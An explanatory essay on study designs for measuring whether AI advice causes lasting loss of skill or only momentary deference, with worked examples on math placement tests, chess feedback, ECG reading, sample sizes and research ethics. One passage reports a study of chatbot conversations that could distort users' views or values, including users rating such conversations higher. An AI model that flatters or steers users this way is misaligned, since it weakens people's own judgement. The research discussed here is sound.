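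Shorter times by themselves don't show that students learned less, so Rismanchian and colleagues turned to a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. Students take it either under supervision or alone. They usually take the test once, practise on the platform and then take it again. To study what students retained, the researchers used questions that the software had assigned at random, because it usually picks questions according to how well a student is doing.

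| Word problems relative to graph problems, over 11 quarters | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | No clear change | −11.6% |
| Odds of a right answer | −25% | +85% |

If students had originally answered 60% of word problems correctly, then with these changes in odds they would now answer about 53% correctly under supervision and 74% without it. An administrator who saw only the unsupervised results would think students had become much better at word problems.

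The decline under supervision is the result that bears on learning, but it is based on 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and its confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% drop in the odds. The evidence for a loss of knowledge is therefore far weaker than the evidence for the changes in time, which comes from millions of records.

### What the comparison assumes

The comparison works only if, without AI, times and scores on word problems would have moved in parallel with those on graph problems. This is plausible for time, because older students were getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems before ChatGPT, and their later speed-up reversed that trend. If newer models that read images also helped students with graph problems, the comparison would still work but would understate the effect of AI.

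The assumption is harder to defend for scores. The answers used to measure retention go back only to mid-2020, when the pandemic had disrupted schooling. Word problems depend on reading as well as mathematics. If later students arrived at college with weaker reading skills, they would do worse on word problems under supervision even if they had never used a chatbot. Scores on the two kinds of problem moved roughly in parallel before ChatGPT's release, but the data for that period cover little more than two years.

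A decline in reading could explain why supervised students got more questions wrong even though unsupervised scores rose, because students who take the test alone can use a chatbot. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that the rise rules out such explanations, since weaker readers should do worse on both tests, but using a chatbot would raise students' scores even if their reading had declined. The rise is good evidence that students use AI on unsupervised tests, but it doesn't explain why supervised students did worse.

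Comparing supervised with unsupervised students also assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike. Colleges differ in their rules on supervision, and those that pay for testing centres may attract different students. These differences matter less if they stayed the same over the years, because the researchers compared changes rather than levels.

Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that the practice records and the test results come from different groups of students, so they cannot show that the students who hurried through word problems were the ones who later got them wrong. Their explanation is still the most likely one, in part because randomised experiments such as the one in Turkish schools found that students who practised with a chatbot did worse without it. If the explanation is right, the errors come from missed practice rather than deskilling.

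### Chess players and logistics planners

On ALEKS, researchers could at least compare two kinds of problem. Many records only allow a comparison between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't, which can show an effect where none exists. Suppose 100 keen chess players would each gain 60 rating points in a year and 100 casual players would each gain 10. AI feedback on their games makes no difference to anyone, but 80 of the keen players use it and only 20 of the casual ones do. The users would gain 50 points on average and the non-users 20.

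| | Keen players | Casual players | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI feedback | 80 | 20 | 50 points |
| Did not use it | 20 | 80 | 20 points |

Users gain 30 points more than non-users, entirely because of who chooses to use the AI. Selection can also bias the comparison in the other direction. If struggling players were the ones who turned to AI, useful feedback could look harmful.

Riedl and Bogert's study of chess players, subtitled *Self-Selection, Skill Gap, and the Hidden Costs of AI Feedback*, deals with this problem. An earlier version, from 2024, reported that stronger players sought AI feedback more often than weaker ones and were more likely to seek it after a loss. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore partly mean comparing strong players with weak ones.

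Comparing each player's results before and after using feedback controls for stable differences such as talent, but not for when players choose to ask for it. If they asked after an unusually bad week, their results would tend to improve anyway because of regression to the mean, and the feedback would look useful. It would look harmful if they asked after an unusually good week.

At work, people often have less choice about whether to use a system. Patricia Kahr and colleagues (2025) studied logistics professionals who worked with an AI planning system over a long period. According to de Jong, the experts' growing trust depended on the system's performance, transparency and consistency, and on their own interpersonal values. A laboratory session is too short to show this, because people need time to find out whether a system is consistent.

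Growing trust does not show that planners' judgement is weakening, and records of how they handle the system's proposals would be just as ambiguous. Suppose they change 20% of its plans in January and 8% in December. The system may have improved, the planners may have learned that some odd-looking plans work, or they may have stopped checking. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how good the unchanged plans were and whether the planners could still produce good ones themselves.

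### What conversation logs can show

Companies that run chatbots have records of what users ask and how the chatbot replies. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an automated method to rate the severity of "disempowerment potential" in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. A conversation had this potential if it could lead users to a distorted view of reality, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values.

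Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand but were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. In some of these cases, Claude wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so a company that judged its chatbot by user ratings could miss the problem or make it worse.

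A rate per conversation does not show how many people are affected. Someone who talks to a chatbot ten times a day has more than 3,000 conversations a year, so even a rare kind of conversation could affect a fair number of heavy users. It could also be concentrated in a few people who return to the same subject every night. These possibilities call for different responses, and researchers can tell them apart only by linking each user's conversations over time.

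Logs help researchers find patterns that nobody thought to test in a laboratory and check whether those patterns become more common. But a log begins when the user starts typing, often after the user has formed an opinion. Suppose a woman asks whether to leave her job, the chatbot encourages her, and she writes the next day that she has resigned. The chatbot may have persuaded her, or she may have decided weeks earlier and wanted help with the letter. The log would look the same in both cases, because it doesn't record what she would have done without the chatbot.

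Chatbot logs don't record what people do elsewhere. If a user stops asking for advice, she may have become more confident in her own judgement, switched to another chatbot or started asking a friend. If she asks about every decision for a year, the log shows that she habitually consults the chatbot, and perhaps defers to it, but not how well she would decide alone.

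## Study designs that could tell lasting change from momentary deference

Researchers have planted errors in advice, tested people as soon as the advice stopped, and tested people weeks later, but they have rarely done all three with the same people and the same errors. One experiment could. For example, researchers could test whether trainee physicians who have used the ECG program that mistakes extra heartbeats for fibrillation keep making that mistake once the program is off. The experiment would have six steps.

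1. Everyone reads a set of tracings without the program, which gives a baseline.
2. The researchers randomly assign half of the trainees to use the program and the other half to work alone.
3. Both groups read the same tracings, some of which have extra heartbeats. Only the advice group sees the program's diagnoses.
4. Minutes later, with the program off, both groups read new tracings.
5. A week later, both groups again read new tracings without the program.
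6. In a final session, both groups can use the program.

The researchers count how often each group makes the program's error of mistaking extra heartbeats for fibrillation, then subtract the control group's error rate from the advice group's. The difference in step 3 is the effect while the advice is present, the difference in step 4 is the carry-over, and the difference in step 5 is the lasting effect.

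With invented numbers, the results might look like this.

| Session | Advice group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| With advice | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Just after removal | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| A week later | 12% | 10% | 2 points |

While the program was on, it added 40 errors per 100 of these tracings. The number of added errors fell to 15 as soon as the program was off, and to 2 within the week. On these figures, about 63% of the effect was momentary, 33% carried over and then faded, and 5% lasted at least a week.

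Like average weights of advice, these averages can hide differences between people. If one trainee in six now made the mistake every time and the rest were unaffected, the error rate just after removal would still be 25%. Researchers should therefore publish the spread of individual scores as well.

The estimate of the momentary part also assumes that nothing else changed between steps 3 and 4. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a similar protocol for AI fact-checking tools and describes a study in which this assumption was a problem. After a practice phase, people judged four claims with the AI and then four without it. In one group, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2%, but tiredness could explain some of the drop because the unaided claims always came last. Trattner recommends randomizing which cases come with advice. This exposes people to more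 advice before the delayed test, so researchers could do it with only a randomly chosen part of the advice group.

### Two kinds of control group

The controls practise reading tracings without advice, so if the advice group does worse a week later, the cause could be missed practice rather than harm from the advice. A third group that spends the session on something unrelated would help separate these possibilities.

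In a hypothetical example from Trattner, people who practised with AI and people who practised alone both judge 70% of new claims correctly some time later, while people who did not practise judge 60% correctly. Practising with AI was then no better than practising alone, but ten percentage points better than not practising. *Althea* (2026), a study of a fact-checking system, included both kinds of control. One group looked for evidence without AI, another did no checking, and the researchers retested everyone about ten days later.

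### When the advice returns

The final session measures the habit of deferring. Trainees have to click to see the program's diagnosis, so the researchers can record how often trainees consult it and how often they follow it when it is wrong.

habit due to earlier use = rate of consulting in the former advice group − rate of consulting in the control group

If the former advice group opens the diagnosis on 80% of tracings and the controls open it on 60%, earlier use has added 20 percentage points to how often people consult the program. If the former advice group again makes the program's error on half of the relevant tracings, this doesn't show that using the program made them more deferential, because they did the same when it was new to them. If the controls also make the error on half of those tracings when they first use the program, the earlier session didn't change how much people defer.

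Shi and colleagues used part of this design when they randomly assigned people to confide in an AI or a person and then asked which they would choose next time. Recording their actual choices would be stronger evidence. Researchers could also make trainees wait several seconds for each of the program's diagnoses, to see who still wants them. This session has to come after the delayed test because it exposes the control group to the program.

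### Why the immediate test is not enough

A study should include a delayed test even if the groups do equally well just after the advice is removed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) uses "performance" for what people can do during practice or immediately after it, and "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support later use. It shows that groups can match in performance but differ in learning. In one experiment it reviews, high school students studied French vocabulary either for 30 minutes in one day or for ten minutes on each of three days. The two groups did almost equally well on a test straight afterwards, but a week later the students who had spread out their study remembered more.

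A program could have a similar delayed effect. Trainees who used it might read tracings as accurately as the controls that same afternoon but forget more by the following week. The effect would then grow after the advice stopped, and the part that "fades" in the calculation above would be negative.

Fatigue can also distort the immediate test. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a ladder-climbing experiment in which people who had little rest between attempts did worse during training but caught up on a later test. In the ECG experiment, the controls may be more tired because they read every tracing themselves. If that leads them to make more mistakes, the carry-over will look smaller than it is.

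### Finding out what changed

Even a large difference at the delayed test would not show whether the trainees were making less effort, trusted the program's judgement, had learned a mistaken rule or had become less skilled. Researchers can add tests to distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers could pay a randomly chosen half of each group for correct diagnoses, which could help separate lower effort from lower ability. In a 1930 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork review, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without a reward and seemed to learn little. When food appeared at the end of the maze on day 11, their errors quickly fell to about the level of rats that had been rewarded throughout. They had learned the maze but had no reason to show it. In the diagnosis study, suppose the advice group trails the controls by ten points without pay and by three points with it. Lower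 effort would then account for about seven points, and the remaining three could reflect ability, or effort that the payment was too small to restore.

**Discrediting the source.** Before the delayed test, researchers could tell half of each group that the program makes systematic mistakes, without saying on which tracings. Trainees who still make the program's error have probably learned it in a way that no longer depends on trusting the program. The controls need to hear the same warning, since it might make anyone more careful. Researchers could also collect confidence ratings. In their memory experiments, Edelson and colleagues interpreted a large drop in confidence after the source was discredited as a sign that the false memory was weak, even when people repeated the error.

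**A study can test people on new cases.** In a second paper, *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), Trattner distinguishes remembering an answer from learning a rule. Suppose a sports drink has helped trained athletes, and someone claims that it will help adults who seldom exercise. A person might remember only the verdict on the drink, or might learn to ask whether the people studied are the people the claim is about, a rule they can also use on a claim about a reading app.

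The same distinction applies to mistakes. The delayed test could include tracings from the aided session, new tracings with extra heartbeats, and tracings that are irregular for another harmless reason, such as a heart rate that rises and falls with breathing. Trainees who make the error only on the old tracings probably remember the program's verdicts. If they also make it on new tracings with extra heartbeats, they have learned a more general rule. If they call every irregular rhythm fibrillation, they have adopted a broader rule than the program's.

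**Measure relearning.** A physician who does badly after years with a program may have lost the skill or may only be rusty. Bjork (2009) distinguishes the storage strength of a skill, meaning how well established it is in memory, from its retrieval strength, meaning how easily a person can call on it at the moment. An ordinary test mainly measures retrieval strength. How quickly someone relearns a skill gives a better idea of what is still stored:

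savings = (cases needed the first time − cases needed to relearn) / cases needed the first time

Suppose a physician originally needed 200 tracings with feedback to reach 90% accuracy. If 40 are enough now, the savings are 0.8, and most of the skill was still there but out of practice. If the physician needs 190, the savings are 0.05, and little of the skill was left. Hospitals seldom have such training records, so researchers would usually have to compare the physician with beginners and with similar colleagues who never used the program. This test should come last because relearning changes the skill being measured.

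Studies could also record what trainees do during the aided session, especially whether they examine a tracing before accepting the diagnosis. *Verification Learning Theory* predicts that people who know an assistant makes mistakes will check it more and, if they get correct explanations afterwards, will judge better on their own months later. An assistant that is always right could then teach people less than a fallible one. So far, only simulations support this prediction, but a study that records checking and includes a delayed test could check whether it holds for people.

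### Why a washout period assumes the answer

A cheaper experiment, called a crossover trial, would have every trainee work both with and without the program, half starting with it and half without, so that each serves as their own control. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, note that this design can in theory match the precision of a trial with separate groups using half as many people.

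The saving depends on the first condition not affecting the second. In the invented example, trainees who began with the program would make the error on 50% of the relevant tracings with it and on 25% just after losing it, a difference of 25 points. Those who began alone would go from 10% to 50%, a difference of 40 points. The average of 32.5 points understates the true effect of 40 because the carry-over raises the unaided error rate of half the trainees.

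Medical researchers try to prevent this with a washout period, a gap long enough for the first treatment to wear off. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* recommends basing the length of this period on scientific evidence such as a drug's half-life, the time it takes for half of the drug to leave the body. Nobody knows how long a mistaken rule for reading ECGs takes to wear off. Researchers who allow a week would be assuming that the rule lasts less than a week, when its duration is what they wanted to measure.

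Some drug trials have left too short a gap between stopping treatment and the final assessment. *A review of clinical trial designs used to detect a disease-modifying effect* (McGhee, Ritchie and colleagues, 2016) examines trials that faced a similar problem, telling drugs that slow Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from drugs that only ease symptoms while patients take them. One Parkinson's trial, DATATOP, stopped the drug selegiline for four to eight weeks before a final assessment. But selegiline permanently disables an enzyme in the brain, which the body replaces with a half-life of 40 days. Patients would have recovered only about 38% of the lost enzyme after four weeks and 62% after eight, so any remaining benefit could still have been relief of symptoms.

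Li and colleagues report that testing for carry-over first, then discarding the second half of the data if carry-over appears, gives biased results. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* advises using crossover trials only when a treatment's effect disappears fairly soon after it stops. Separate groups are safer for studying lasting effects.

### Dropout and refusal

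Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can stop being comparable if people drop out. Suppose 200 trainees used the program. A week later, 40 of them would make the program's error on 40% of the relevant tracings and the other 160 on 10%, an average of 16%. The controls make the error on 10%, so the true lasting effect is six percentage points. If half of the 40 worst-affected trainees find unaided work unpleasant and don't come back, the average among those who remain is 13.3%, and the apparent effect is only 3.3 points.

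Similar return rates in both groups, as in Barcaui's experiment, would not rule out bias from dropout. Trattner recommends reporting how many people were assigned to each group and how many returned, and calculating how the result would change under different assumptions about those who did not return. Paying participants more for the last session than for the first would reduce dropout.

Some people may refuse to take part. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment in August 2025 on how much AI tools speed up software developers. More and more developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI, and METR concluded that its data had become unreliable. This problem would be worse in a study of lasting deference, because the people least willing to give up the program may be the ones it has affected most.

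### Practice, outside help and changing models

Each test also gives people practice. Trainees who read 20 tracings just after the program is removed may do better a week later than they would have without that test. If the practice helps both groups equally, the difference between them is unaffected, but it could help the advice group more by giving them a chance to recover from the program's influence. The simplest check is to have a random half of each group skip the immediate test.

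People in the control group may use AI at home, which makes the groups more alike. If a quarter of them do, and this use affects them as much as the program affects the advice group, a true lasting effect of 2 points will look like 1.5. Asking people about outside help identifies only those who admit it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) excluded the 17 of its 486 students who said they had consulted outside sources. Such exclusions can also introduce bias if they remove more people from one group than from another, as happened in the first fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues.

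Supervised tests prevent cheating during the sessions but don't stop participants from using AI between them. Planting a distinctive error in the program's advice gives some protection, because a control who asks an ordinary chatbot about ECGs during the week is unlikely to pick up that error. The chatbot may still make the control better or worse at reading ECGs, so a study that measured only general accuracy would lack this protection.

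During a study that lasts for months, the company that runs the chatbot may replace the model. Random assignment still keeps the comparison fair if both groups take part over the same period, but the result is then an average over several models. Trattner suggests that researchers either show everyone the same saved answers or keep a record of model versions, instructions and outputs. Saved answers make the study easier to interpret, but by the time it is published, people may be using a model that makes different mistakes.

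### How many people a small effect requires

Effects that have mostly faded are hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need roughly:

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation of people's scores / difference to detect)²

Suppose each trainee reads 20 tracings with extra heartbeats in the delayed test, and the trainees' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To detect the lasting effect of 2 points, the researchers need 15.7 × (15/2)², or about 880 trainees in each group. If 80% of the trainees return for the test, the researchers have to recruit 1,100 per group, or 2,200 in all. With the same standard deviation, 16 per group would be enough to detect the carry-over of 15 points. A study planned around the immediate effect will usually be far too small to measure the effect that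 remains a week later.

If trainees' baseline scores have a correlation of 0.6 with their later scores, adjusting for the baseline lowers the number needed by 36%, from 880 to about 560 per group after dropout. If contamination from outside use of AI shrinks the apparent effect from 2 points to 1.5, the number needed rises from the original 880 to nearly 1,600.

The formula treats the tracings as if they represented all tracings of their kind. If a study uses only a few tracings, the result may depend on which ones the researchers chose, and recruiting more people does not fix this. Trattner therefore recommends simulating the whole study, varying both the people and the cases, instead of using a simple formula. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used a simulation based on pilot data to set its target of 400 participants.

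### When a non-significant result means recovery

Suppose the researchers can recruit only 50 trainees per group and again find a difference of 2 points after a week. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +8 points, so the difference is not statistically significant. This result would not show that the trainees had recovered, because the interval includes 7.5 points, half of the original carry-over.

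To show recovery, researchers have to choose an equivalence margin beforehand, which is the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margin and its negative, which amounts to testing at the 5% level that the effect is within those limits. With a margin of 5 points, the results for two sizes of study would be as follows.

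| Trainees per group | Difference after a week | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 points | −2.9 to +6.9 | Unresolved |
| 880 | 2 points | +0.8 to +3.2 | Too small to matter, by the chosen margin |

In the larger study the difference is also statistically significant, so the program had a real effect, but one small enough that the researchers had agreed in advance to treat it as negligible. With a margin of 3 points, the same data would not have shown that the effect was negligible. Researchers who set the margin after seeing the results can therefore choose which conclusion to reach. The right margin depends on the consequences of the mistake being studied, and if that mistake puts patients on anticoagulants, even 3 points may be too wide.

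Real data will often fall between the two conclusions, as in the study Trattner describes. The study randomly assigned 552 adults to three kinds of practice at judging health claims, and 474 returned after a median of eight days. During practice, one AI group saw the AI's answer first, while another saw the evidence and made a judgement before the answer appeared. The odds of a correct judgement on new claims were 0.79 times as high in the evidence-first group as in the answer-first group, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 1.002. The study therefore did not establish a difference, nor did it establish equivalence with a margin of 5 points.

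Researchers can also go wrong by comparing significance levels. Suppose that, with 50 trainees per group, the effect is 6.5 points just after removal and 5.5 a week later. Only the first is statistically significant, though the effect has hardly changed. To claim that the effect faded, researchers would need to estimate the decline, with a confidence interval.

### How long to wait, and what it costs

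In the invented example, the effect fell from 15 points to 2 in a week. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion each week, it would be about 0.3 points after two weeks and practically zero after a month. But it could instead level off at 2 points and stay there for years. A second follow-up could in principle distinguish these two cases, but detecting such a small difference would take a very large study.

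McGhee and colleagues similarly concluded that none of the 128 drug trials they reviewed had convincingly shown that a drug slowed the disease rather than easing its symptoms. They favour long trials in which researchers assess patients several times to see whether the difference between groups keeps growing. In a study of deference, researchers would instead check whether the difference persists. Testing different people after each delay would keep earlier tests from influencing later ones, but it would require many more participants.

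The delay before testing should match the situation the study is meant to inform. A hospital worried about a computer failure needs to know how physicians read tracings on the first day without the program, while a medical school needs to know how its graduates will do in a hospital that doesn't have it. Trattner suggests a first delayed test after 7 to 14 days, and longer follow-ups where people use a tool repeatedly in their work or education. A test given long after a 15-minute session still measures only the effects of those 15 minutes of use.

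The cost depends mostly on who takes part. In the experiments reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, online participants received about $15 an hour. At that rate, paying 2,200 people for two hours each would cost $66,000. Trainee physicians would cost more and be much harder to find in such numbers. Researchers with less money could drop the extra groups, focus on one comparison and report a wide confidence interval. They could also study online participants first, then use a smaller group of physicians to check whether professionals respond similarly.

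### Giving people wrong advice

The experiment tries to teach some participants a mistake, and those who learn it may continue to believe it. A false memory of a film, like those in Edelson's experiments, is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a trainee who learns to label extra heartbeats as fibrillation could misdiagnose a patient during the week before the delayed test.

Correcting the mistake immediately would protect patients but remove the effect the researchers want to measure. Trattner holds that they should not withhold a necessary correction merely to protect the results. Researchers could avoid this conflict by using material with no application outside the study, such as the invented disease in Vicente and Matute's experiments, so that delaying the correction by a week does no harm. However, the results would then be less informative about real diagnosis. Researchers could instead study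 people who already use a program with known faults. They would not have to plant errors, but they would have a duty to tell the hospital about the faults and usually could not assign participants at random.

Physicians should not have to treat real patients without a tool they would normally use, so Trattner recommends simulations or past cases for the part of the study that removes advice. Before people agree to take part, researchers can tell them that some of the advice will be wrong, but not which advice. This may make them more suspicious than they would be at work, but it lets them give informed consent.

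At the end of the study, the researchers should tell everyone which diagnoses were wrong and why. Telling people that the program was unreliable is not enough, since trainees who have absorbed its rule may not connect the mistake with the program. They need to practise telling extra heartbeats from real fibrillation on example tracings, with correct feedback, as they already do in the relearning test. The researchers should then give them a few more new tracings and keep teaching anyone who still makes the error.
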